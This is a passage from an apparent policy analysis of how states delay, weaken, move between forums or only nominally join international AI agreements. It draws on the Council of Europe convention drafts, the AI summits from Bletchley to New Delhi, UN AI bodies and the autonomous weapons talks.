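The two-year figures are the least reliable because they assume that the trend continues. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly software work, and an eightfold increase in task length does not mean an eightfold increase in danger. Task length is also a poor guide to the danger of autonomous weapons, since a cheap drone can pick a target without being able to complete long software tasks. The calculation matters most for agreements on frontier models, because safety tests based on what models can do when the agreement is drafted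 may be out of date before a postponed signing.

### The case for waiting

Waiting is sometimes the better choice, because rules written too early may restrict the wrong thing and treaties are hard to amend. Fast progress in AI can strengthen the case for waiting, since a detailed rule about today's models may soon be useless.

Waiting is justified if it is likely to produce information that would change the text, and if little irreversible harm happens during the delay. A state that asks for more study is therefore more convincing when it names the question, sets a date for the answer and accepts some temporary restraint until then. Governments can also adopt a simple rule now and set a date for revising it, so that a rule is in force while they learn more. This works less well for rules that require expensive changes, such as new factories or ships, because a later revision cannot recover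 the money.

The autonomous weapons talks are a test of the claim that more study was needed. Burkhalter reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that in September 2026, after years of study, the parties agreed on a description of these weapons and on some basic principles. Russia still refused to negotiate two months later, so the missing definition was not the main obstacle for Moscow. However, neither Russia nor the United States had promised to accept a treaty once the definition was ready.

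### Voting, deadlines and leaving

Majority voting is the obvious remedy when one state blocks all the others. Many international bodies settle procedural disputes by vote, but the CCW does not. A modest reform would let its parties vote on the agenda and speaking order while still requiring consensus on the text of a treaty. This would have ended the November dispute over observers quickly, and Russia would have kept its veto over the substance. But the parties would presumably have to adopt the reform by consensus, so any state that benefits from the present practice could block it.

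Voting did not prevent delay at the IMO, whose members voted to adjourn. Majority rule keeps a lone objector from blocking talks, but it does much less against a power that can frighten or persuade enough voters. A secret ballot would protect frightened governments, though it would also hide their votes from their own citizens.

Deadlines have a poor record in these cases. The UN secretary-general's target of 2026 for a treaty on autonomous weapons passed without one, and the IMO's date of 4 December was absorbed into a longer committee meeting. In both cases, missing the date led only to a new date. The EU's deadline was stronger because the duties would have applied automatically in August 2026 unless legislators acted. That deadline failed too, but legislators had to pass a law and defend it in public. A treaty body could copy this by agreeing in advance that an unfinished text goes to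 a vote on a fixed day.

States can also leave a stalled forum and write a treaty without the reluctant ones. They did so for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to deal with either to their satisfaction. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a similar "parallel process" on autonomous weapons, and Amnesty International has made a similar call. No participant can stall such a process with a veto, and the threat to start one may make a blocking state more flexible.

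A ban among willing states may leave out the most important ones. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine ban. Supporters reply that such a ban can still put pressure on the states outside it, and Stern judges that this largely worked for landmines. But Burkhalter notes that several countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban, so the pressure can weaken when states feel threatened.

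When great powers delay talks, other states can make an agreement without them, but this works better for some AI agreements than others. Many countries could buy or build cheap autonomous drones, so a treaty among a hundred of them would restrain likely future users even without the great powers. An agreement on frontier models that left out the United States and China would cover very few of the companies that build them.

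## Weakening the text: how an agreement comes to demand less

A government that cannot delay an agreement can still try to dilute it, which means changing the text so that it demands less, covers less or binds fewer actors. Dilution suits a reluctant government because the talks appear to succeed and nobody has to explain a refusal. It is easier to study than delay because successive drafts often survive and can be compared. But drafts seldom show who asked for a change, and a weaker text may just be a compromise among states that sincerely want different things.

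### How a clause loses its force

Suppose a draft treaty says, "Each party shall ensure that developers test advanced AI models before release." The table shows how this clause could be weakened one step at a time. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | What the clause now requires | What a party may do |
|---|---|---|
| Softer verb | "Seek to ensure" that developers test advanced models | Try, and fail |
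| Qualifier | Seek to ensure this "where appropriate" | Decide that testing a particular model is not appropriate |
| Exemption | The same, except for models related to national security | Call a model a security matter |
| Narrower scope | The same, but only for models that public authorities use | Leave commercial models alone |
| Optional clause | The same, but only for parties that declare they accept the clause | Join the treaty and never make the declaration |

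Under the wording in the last row, a state could join the treaty without having a single model tested. Yet each change has a respectable argument behind it. "Where appropriate" means regulators don't have to test software like spell-checkers, and most governments have good reasons to keep some security work secret. Delegates who want the clause to fail can therefore propose the same changes as delegates who want it to work.

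Adding topics to the agenda can weaken a text without changing any clause. If the organisers of a meeting on dangerous AI add jobs, energy and access to computing, delegates have less time to discuss the danger. The final text may be long and easy to agree on but hardly mention it.

### Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme

In a 1980 study of fisheries talks, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal explained why agreements that need everyone's consent tend to be weak. Under his law of the least ambitious programme, when every significant party must agree and each judges the measure on its own merits, they will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts.

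In a simple example, five states are negotiating how strict a set of rules should be, on a scale where 0 means no agreement. Each state accepts any text that is closer than 0 to the strictness it prefers, so its upper limit is twice that level.

| State | Strictness it wants | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 14 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 2 |

Under a consensus rule, nothing above 2 passes, although the other four states would accept up to 6. A text of 2 leaves E no better off than no agreement, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. If E pretends to want 0.5, the others believe it will reject anything above 1, and the ceiling falls to 1, which is exactly what E wants.

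E is resisting informally in the second case but not in the first, where it honestly wants less than the others do. The other states cannot easily tell the two cases apart. They could insist on 1.5, which E prefers to no agreement if it is bluffing, but if E is telling the truth, they would lose the agreement.

Majority voting removes E's advantage. A, B and C form a majority, and all three prefer any text below 12 to no agreement. If states can also propose amendments, the text should settle at 6, the level that C, the middle state, wants. C, D and E would vote down anything stricter, and A, B and C would vote down anything weaker. E's lie makes no difference, because C is still in the middle. But E can refuse to ratify a treaty it dislikes, so majority voting produces a stricter treaty with fewer members.

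*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Jon Hovi and Detlef Sprinz, includes voting among the limits to the law. Hovi and Sprinz also point out that when talks fail, states often fall back on an existing agreement rather than acting alone. This matters for AI because governments often defend a weak text as a first step. Suppose the five states adopt a text of 2 and meet again to strengthen it. E already has a stricter text than it wanted and will veto any increase, while the others will veto any reduction. Under a consensus rule, the text stays at 2 until E changes its mind.

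The others could also offer E something in return for accepting the text, and E would then judge the text and the offer together. A text of 5 is 4 points from E's wish and no agreement is only 1 point away, so the offer would have to be worth more than 3 points. Threats can also get E to accept. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint proposes that middle powers make access to their markets, schools, hospitals and courts conditional on measurable safety commitments.

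### The Council of Europe convention: two drafts and a final text

Two 2023 drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention are public, which allows an unusually close comparison with the final text of 2024. Several provisions in the first, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), differ markedly from the final version.

| Subject | July 2023 draft | Final text |
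|---|---|---|
| Safety | States take measures "to ensure" adequate safety, security and robustness requirements | States take measures, "as appropriate", to "promote" reliability, which "could include" requirements on quality and security |
| People dealing with an AI system | They have a right to know it, unless it is obvious, and where appropriate can choose a human instead | States "seek to ensure" that they are told, "as appropriate for the context" |
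| Bans on certain uses | States put mechanisms in place for a moratorium or ban | States "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban |
| Publishing efforts to reduce risk | States require it where appropriate | No provision |
| Complaints | No provision | People can complain to the authorities |
| Reports by states | No provision | Each party reports within two years of joining, and periodically after that |

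The duties concerning AI systems mostly became softer, but the final text gave people a way to complain and required states to report on what they do. Unlike the July draft, it also calls for testing, where appropriate, when someone significantly modifies a system.

The comparison overstates the weakening in one respect. The committee's chair had drafted most of the July articles, including all the stronger wording in the table, and the negotiators had not yet discussed them. The table therefore shows wording that states declined to accept, rather than commitments they had made and then withdrawn.

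### Who asked for what

The main dispute was about private companies. The July draft treated them like public authorities. The December 2023 draft set out three options. One covered everyone equally. Another applied the treaty to public authorities, while states would only have to take "appropriate steps" on private companies.

The final text is close to that second option. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

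Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, used interviews with people involved to establish who wanted to limit the treaty's coverage of companies. The United States made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate companies, and the Biden administration could do little without it. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. It lost that argument but won a requirement that every party declare its choice.

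Companies do not seem to have driven the change. According to Hoxtell, they realised early that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them, and far fewer of their representatives attended after the July draft came out.

The American success does not quite follow from Underdal's law as people usually apply it, because the United States had no vote on the committee. Only the Council of Europe's 46 members could vote. The United States could still weaken the text because other governments wanted it to join the treaty. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states thought that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They also had little to lose from a weaker treaty, since the EU's own AI Act would bind them anyway.

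The two sides reversed roles on national security. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to prevent governments that disregard human rights from joining and then exempting themselves on security grounds. The Commission could not agree because EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave it no mandate to include the subject in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

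The wording of the exemption also loosened. One option in the December draft exempted activities to protect "essential" national security interests, "if" they complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the draft option, a state that failed to comply would lose the exemption, but the consequence is less clear under the final wording. Hoxtell nevertheless counts the reference to international law as a success for civil society groups, which had feared a blanket exemption. The treaty also excludes national defence, but this is weak evidence of dilution because the Council of Europe's founding statute already puts defence outside the organisation's scope.

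The United States and the Commission each weakened the treaty, but the evidence suggests that they bargained openly and did not conceal what they wanted. The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, as a sincere bargainer would once the others had met its demand. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022, but they were waiting for their negotiating mandate, which arrived that November. Most of this evidence comes from participants, who may remember their own side's motives too favourably.

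### What the concessions bought

The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had asked for the flexibility on companies, all signed the convention. By late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it. Ratification is often slow, and the American government changed hands four months after the United States signed, but so far the concessions have secured the four countries' signatures without legally binding them.

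The Dutch Treaty Database records declarations on companies under the optional clause from only three of the 21 signatories. The other 18 can wait until they ratify to make one. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify. The European Union will apply the principles through the AI Act, so in practice some of what it promises depends on the high-risk rules that its legislators have postponed.

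PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always held that such a treaty should cover private actors. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the assembly called on member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratify it. If most did so, they could reverse much of the weakening without renegotiating the text.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

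The AI summits show how a new theme can displace an old one. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about the safety of frontier models, but the fourth, in New Delhi in 2026, was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

| Summit | What the main text contains on severe risk | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A warning that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
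| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Named severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Praise for the work of the two earlier summits on safety, but no warning of catastrophic harm | 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
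| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing in the draft of 10 February, which discusses security only in general terms | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, including the United States and China |

The Mint column traces the drift away from safety through the summits' titles, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. The titles are at best a rough guide to the texts, which began to weaken only in Paris. The Seoul summit had already dropped "Safety" from its name, but its ministerial text was more specific about severe risk than Bletchley's.

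The New Delhi text is the mildest of the four. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from eleven days before countries endorsed the declaration, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and has governments "take note" of something six times. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. The section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The final declaration kept the draft's sentence on secure and trustworthy AI and contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). By late March, 91 countries and organisations had endorsed it, up from 88, by the Indian government's count in New India Samachar (2026).

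Promises by companies changed in a similar way. In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In New Delhi, leading AI companies, including Indian ones, endorsed two voluntary commitments, reported in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Mint column describes these as broad commitments to study the impact of AI, which a company can do without holding back a dangerous model.

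### Dilution, or a wider membership?

The Mint column calls the New Delhi declaration empty language that dozens of countries can sign "without changing a thing". Defenders of the summits can reply that the text reflects what a larger group of countries wants. A government with no frontier developer at home may reasonably care more about computing power, skills and energy than about models it doesn't build, and a declaration devoted to catastrophic risk would neglect those priorities.

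Underdal's law gives this reply some support. If a text needs everyone's consent, adding countries can reduce the most it can demand but never increase it. The number of countries endorsing the main text roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, so the text could have become weaker even if every government had been sincere.

But the reply does more to explain why the new themes appeared than why the old one disappeared. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria all endorsed the Bletchley warning in 2023, so a concern with development did not stop them from mentioning catastrophic harm. The New Delhi text covers seven themes and could have included a sentence on catastrophic harm. The founding members could also have issued a second, smaller statement, just as leaders and ministers issued separate statements in Seoul.

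The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union endorsed both the Bletchley and the New Delhi texts, so at least some of the change came from governments that had endorsed the first text. US priorities had shifted most visibly, since by 2026 the United States openly opposed global governance of AI. The repeated use of "voluntary" in the draft would suit that position, but it would also suit India and many others, and the draft does not show who asked for it. The texts became weaker on severe risk, so the effect was dilution, but there is not enough evidence to call it informal resistance by any particular state.

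Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. A proposal there to restore one sentence on catastrophic harm would be a simple way to test whether governments object to the subject itself, because the sentence would not commit them to anything. Any government that opposed it would have to explain why.

### Depth, membership and optional protocols

An agreement's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* notes that human rights treaties with more rigid provisions often have fewer ratifications, which suggests a trade-off between depth and membership. If so, whether a diluted text is worth having depends largely on which states would stay out of a stricter one.

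The earlier example of five states shows why. They could choose between a weak text with a strictness of 2, which all five would join, and a treaty with a strictness of 5, which all but E would join. A crude measure of the result is the strictness multiplied by the share of the world's frontier AI industry covered. If each state has a fifth of the industry, the weak text scores 2 and the stricter treaty scores 4. If E has 80% and the others have 5% each, the weak text still scores 2, but the stricter treaty scores only 1. The weak text scores higher once E's share passes 60%.

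The UN panel estimates the American share of the largest AI supercomputers at about 75%, which is above that line. This is a serious argument for accepting substantial dilution to keep the United States in an agreement on frontier models. The argument is much weaker for autonomous weapons, which many countries can build. The measure also assumes that a rule half as strict does half as much good. If a rule is too weak to stop a dangerous release, applying it to the whole industry does no good.

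Optional protocols are a common way around the choice. All the states join a basic treaty, and those that want more sign a stricter protocol to it. The CCW works like this, with separate protocols on mines, lasers and other weapons, and the preamble of the Council of Europe's convention allows for further instruments. In the example, the protocol would be worth having in one case but not in the other:

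| Arrangement | Score if each state has 20% of the industry | Score if E has 80% and the others 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Weak text of 2, five members | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stricter treaty of 5, four members | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Weak text of 2 with an optional protocol of 5 | 3.8 | 2.45 |

The protocol does slightly worse than the stricter treaty in the first column because D does not sign it. State D wants 3 and would accept 5 over no treaty at all. But once there is a basic treaty of 2, which is closer to 3 than 5 is, D signs only that. A reluctant government could therefore support a weak treaty with an optional protocol, expecting the basic text to satisfy states that might otherwise have joined a stricter treaty.

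A protocol also puts its members at a disadvantage if their competitors stay out. Drafters can reduce this risk by delaying its entry into force until states with enough of the industry have joined. But if they set the threshold at half of the world's computing power for AI, no protocol could take effect without the United States, according to the UN panel's figures. The United States could then block the protocol by staying out, regaining the veto that the protocol was meant to avoid.

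## Moving the issue to another forum

A government can also try forum shifting, which means moving an issue to a body whose members, rules or mandate suit it better. It may do this to escape a body where one member blocks everything, or to take the issue away from a body that is about to adopt rules the government dislikes. In either case, it will probably say that the new body is better suited to the issue.

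Most of the evidence on forum shifting comes from trade, energy, health and arms control. The main AI bodies discussed here date from August 2025 or later, so there has been little time to see how they affect safety rules.

### Three forms of forum shifting

A state can move an issue from one existing international body to another. In the 1980s, American companies wanted stricter patent protection but met resistance from developing countries in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how rich countries moved the subject into the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Developing countries expected those talks to cover little more than counterfeit goods, but in 1994 they accepted a broad agreement because they feared exclusion from the new trading system.

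A state can also create a rival body. Germany thought the International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels, so it led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. Seventy-five states signed its statute at the founding conference, although the older agency's secretariat and the United States had resisted it. The United States later signed too.

Finally, states can create so many bodies that none has authority. A reluctant government can then answer any proposal by saying that another body is dealing with it. Bodies can also multiply by accident. The UN founded UNAIDS to coordinate its work on AIDS, but the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme kept their own programmes. Morse and Keohane judge that UNAIDS in effect added one more organization to the many already working on AIDS.

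### Contested multilateralism

Morse and Keohane use "contested multilateralism" for the use of one international institution to challenge another. They set three criteria:

1. An institution with a mission and established rules already covers the subject.
2. A dissatisfied coalition moves its activity to a different institution, which may be old or new.
3. The rules or practices of that institution conflict with the existing ones or significantly modify them.

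"Contested Multilateralism", a 2014 paper by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, calls moving an issue to an existing body "regime shifting", a term from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, and calls founding a new body "competitive regime creation". The paper has no separate category for creating so many bodies that none has authority.

In Morse and Keohane's account, the process starts when a coalition fails to change an institution from within. If the coalition has no outside alternative, nothing changes. If it has one and the other members believe the coalition would use it, the institution should normally adapt, and nobody needs to leave. A contest becomes possible when the other members don't believe the threat, or when they believe it but a member with a veto blocks the change. Morse and Keohane therefore expect more contests where change requires unanimity. The treaties on landmines and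 cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW, fit that expectation, but they did not test it systematically.

Nearly all of their main cases involve coalitions that wanted to do more than the old body allowed. In an opposite example, which they mention in passing, wealthy states built separate arrangements on migration that limited the effect of their duties under the 1951 refugee convention. This is closer to informal resistance, because the duties themselves stayed in place.

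### Inclusive and exclusive institutional balancing

The political scientist Kai He (2008) developed a version of soft balancing that works through institutions. He calls it institutional balancing, and it means countering a threat or pressure by starting, using or dominating international bodies. He and Feng (2018), in *Game of Institutional Balancing*, distinguish two main strategies:

- **Inclusive institutional balancing** brings the rival into a body so that its rules constrain the rival. Southeast Asian governments did this with China in the 1990s through the ASEAN Regional Forum, a regional security dialogue.
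- **Exclusive institutional balancing** keeps the rival out, so that cooperation among the members puts pressure on it. He and Feng's example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact led by the United States whose entry standards were too high for China.

An excluded state can respond by backing a different body, as China did when it supported a trade pact started by ASEAN. Kai He and Huiyun Feng call this inter-institutional balancing.

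They expect a leading power to prefer exclusion, because it wants to protect the existing system, and a challenger to prefer inclusion, because it needs recognition. Their test case is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China opened it to every country, including the United States. In 2015, 57 states became founding members, among them Britain, Germany and France. The United States stayed out and tried to dissuade its allies from joining. Kai He (2018), in *Role conceptions, order transition and institutional balancing in the Asia-Pacific*, instead expects challengers to use both exclusion and inclusion. That version is harder to test, since almost anything China did would fit it.

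### How states negotiated the UN panel and Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They spent January to August 2025 negotiating what the two bodies could do, with Costa Rica and Spain leading the talks. Two passages changed repeatedly between the UN's published drafts (2025) and the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

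| Text | Military AI | What should follow the Dialogue's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | Describes an earlier UN agreement as covering the "non-military domain" | No provision |
| Third revision, 24 June | The resolution "does not touch" the development or use of military AI | Talks on a separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The activities of the panel and Dialogue are "limited to the non-military domain" | Governments negotiate a declaration |
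| Final text, 26 August | The same | Governments hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

The military clause became stricter in two successive UN drafts. The draft of 24 June limited the resolution to non-military AI, and the draft of 17 July also limited the work of the two bodies. No public account seems to name the governments that asked for these changes. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, takes the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in separate security forums. The Biden administration had already left military uses out of its own UN resolution in 2024 to keep them on a separate track, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* conversely excludes civilian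 AI.

The division is awkward for AI safety because many systems have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from the human rights group Global Partners Digital, warned that the clause could put many such systems outside the two bodies' remit.

The provision on what should follow the Dialogue was weakened late in the drafting. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the June draft provided for a separate resolution on AI governance. The July draft provided for a declaration instead. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors, called that draft final and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Before the Assembly adopted the text more than five weeks later, "negotiations" became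 "consultations" and the declaration was removed, so at least one government presumably did object.

The softer wording is poor evidence of resistance. A government that wanted to keep the UN out of AI rulemaking would have welcomed these changes, but Global Partners Digital, which wanted strong human rights protections, had itself urged that the Dialogue avoid outcomes negotiated only by states.

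States also disagreed about who should choose the panel's forty experts. The G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said in June 2025 that it could not support the draft and wanted member states to have the leading role. Many Western governments preferred an independent process led by experts. Under the compromise, the secretary-general recommends the experts, giving "due consideration" to states' nominations, and the Assembly appoints them. The experts' reports must be "non-prescriptive". CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* traces this condition to the draft of 4 June.

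### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. Four weeks later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 to 2, according to the UN account of the meeting, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee's links to state institutions. The remaining 72 members took no part, and their reasons are not known.

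UN Secretary-General Guterres said the Dialogue would help make AI systems safe, make national rules compatible and encourage open innovation, and would give every country a seat. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" the technology. China supports the UN's role and says that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS believes China also wants to weaken American leadership, since rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence.

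If CSIS is right, China's support for the UN is a form of inclusive institutional balancing, which constrains the United States only if it takes part. The United States has taken part only to a limited extent. It missed the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025 but sent a White House adviser to speak about AI adoption and economic growth at the first session in Geneva in July 2026.

More than 1,500 written submissions preceded that session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to build and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Moving AI governance to a body of 193 governments could therefore push safety down the agenda, even if nobody intends it. So far safety has stayed on the agenda. It was one of four themes in Geneva, and the panel's first report covered security and warned that methods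 for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

### China's organization and Pax Silica

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and it now has 29 signatories. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperating on innovation, which will help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers described it as more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. The speakers were anonymous, so their views show how some policy specialists see the organization, not what any government thinks.

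In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government complains more broadly that China has growing influence over international bodies, and makes countering that influence a policy goal. The concern has some basis. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with developing countries in earlier UN talks to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference. These principles would make it harder to agree on inspections, although China was not the only state to favour them.

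The organization does not yet meet Morse and Keohane's third criterion, because it has no known rules that conflict with those of the UN bodies. In its action plan, China treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance. The new organization could complement the UN, or China could use it as an alternative if the UN adopts something China dislikes. The organization has attracted much less support than the infrastructure bank did, perhaps because the bank had money to lend.

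The main new US-led grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories, including the European Union, after its second summit in June 2026. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement that favours economic growth through AI. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues questioned what Pax Silica offers without a public plan, and said that many members mainly want assurance of continued access to American models. They also feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organization would deepen the split of AI governance into two camps.

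Chinese officials have condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. The complaint predates Pax Silica, a supply-chain group without China, but would apply to it too.

The pattern gives He and Feng's theory only limited support, although the leading power excluded its rival and the challenger invited everyone, as the theory would predict. The United States was also the leading power in 2024, when it sponsored a UN resolution on AI. Its approach changed with its government, not with its position in the world. A group meant to make supplies less dependent on China would also have reason to exclude China regardless of AI governance.

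### Whether several forums weaken safety rules

Critics of multiple forums argue that states will join whichever body has the weakest requirements. Defenders reply that work can continue in one body when a veto stops it in another. The earlier example of five states shows that both can be right. Under a consensus rule, E holds the text to a strictness of 2. If the other four states set up their own body, they can agree on 5. E can then found a rival body with a text of 1.5. D wants 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 5, so it leaves the four-state body and joins E's. E's move works only if D can use its membership in the rival body as an excuse for staying out of the stricter one.

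Past cases outside AI give good support to those who defend moving an issue to another forum. New bodies produced stricter rules on patents and landmines and a more effective vaccine programme. The threat of a move can also improve the original body. After European courts struck down EU measures that carried out UN terrorism sanctions, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review individual listings. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through that review and only three requests had failed. But Morse and Keohane chose these cases to illustrate a concept, and an issue that faded away after a move would be less likely to be studied.

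*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* offers a way to reconcile the two claims. It argues that a contest between institutions reduces the gains from cooperation in the short run, but that dissatisfied states show how determined they are by accepting this loss. The older institution may then accommodate them, which leaves everyone better off later. Fast progress in AI increases the losses from waiting for that accommodation.

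Multiple forums have kept discussion and research on AI going. The General Assembly could call for negotiations on autonomous weapons while the CCW was deadlocked, and the scientific panel produced a report despite American opposition. There is much less evidence that these forums have produced rules. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, finds that efforts on AI and security grew broader and deeper in 2025 but that many conversations remained exploratory. Just Security reports that participants at talks in Geneva in June 2026 wanted one universal process on military AI within the UN, and expects the patchwork of existing initiatives to make this difficult. It also attributes the difficulty to the great powers' reluctance to make rules together, which merging the forums would not change.

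Multiple forums also strain small governments with few officials working on AI. In the second week of July 2026, Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society, all on overlapping dates.

### Evidence that a move was meant to stall

Wanting a different forum is normal, so an observer needs more than the move itself to infer an intention to stall. Four kinds of evidence would help:

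- **Timing.** The state proposed the move when the first body was close to a decision.
- **Powers.** The new body could not adopt what the first was about to adopt, because of its mandate, members or voting rule.
- **Later effort.** The state brought no proposals, money or negotiators to the new body, or objected to progress there as well.
- **Records.** Instructions or minutes show that officials expected the move to slow the agreement.

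Records would be the best proof of why a state moved an issue to another forum, but they seldom become public soon. Of the other evidence, the state's later effort in the new forum is probably the most useful, because a state that honestly prefers a forum should try to get something done there. The United States did so on patents, pressing in the trade talks until it had an agreement that the WTO could enforce. Similarly, a state that keeps military AI out of a civilian body because it prefers a military one should support work on the issue there.

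The Biden administration passes this test, since it kept military uses on a separate track and then endorsed the REAIM text of 2024. The Trump administration voted against two UN resolutions on military AI in 2025, one of them on AI in nuclear command systems. It did so openly, so it was not using a change of forum to hide its opposition. Russia also opposed both resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It isn't known whether Russia asked for the panel's terms to exclude military uses. If it did, it kept the subject out of one forum and then opposed it in another, which would be good evidence of stalling.

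A state can also stall by insisting that an issue stay in its current forum. Campaigners suspected this in 2023, when the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave its expert group a long mandate. The same evidence applies, but here it comes from what the state does in the forum it is defending.

The Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, offers a chance to apply these tests. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. A government might argue there that safety belongs in the Chinese-led organization or in a US-led group. That argument would be credible if the body had a safety programme and the government had contributed to it, and suspicious if neither were true.

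## Agreeing without carrying out

A government that fails to stop an agreement can still join it without changing its conduct as the agreement requires, which is called nominal participation. The government gets credit at the signing, when journalists are watching, and its failure to act comes to light years later, if at all.

Most promises states have made about AI are less than three years old and require little, so there are few clear cases of a state breaking one. The main theories of why states break their promises come from research on environmental, trade and arms-control treaties.

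### Forms of nominal participation

The most extreme example is the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known. The convention banned such weapons outright but had no inspectors who could have detected the programme.

Other parties have neglected the same convention in more routine ways. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and related activities, but in most years since then fewer than half have sent one. The convention's support unit in Geneva had only three staff for most of its existence.

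| Form | How it lets a government do little | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague promise | No conduct clearly breaks it | New Delhi summit declaration |
| Unwritten understanding | Each side can later describe it differently | US–China understanding on military AI |
| Dialogue in place of commitments | Holding a meeting counts as success | US–China dialogue on AI, if nothing follows it |
| Missed reports | Nobody can tell who is complying | Biological Weapons Convention |
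| Underfunded body | Staff cannot check on members or help them | The same convention's support unit |
| Signature without ratification | Most of the duties never apply | Council of Europe's AI convention, so far |

### Why states fail to comply

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep their treaties. Governments help write the terms, and officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to reconsider it every time. They attributed failures to comply mostly to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that large social and economic changes take. They thought deliberate violations were rare and sanctions seldom useful, and recommended reporting, technical help and discussion instead.

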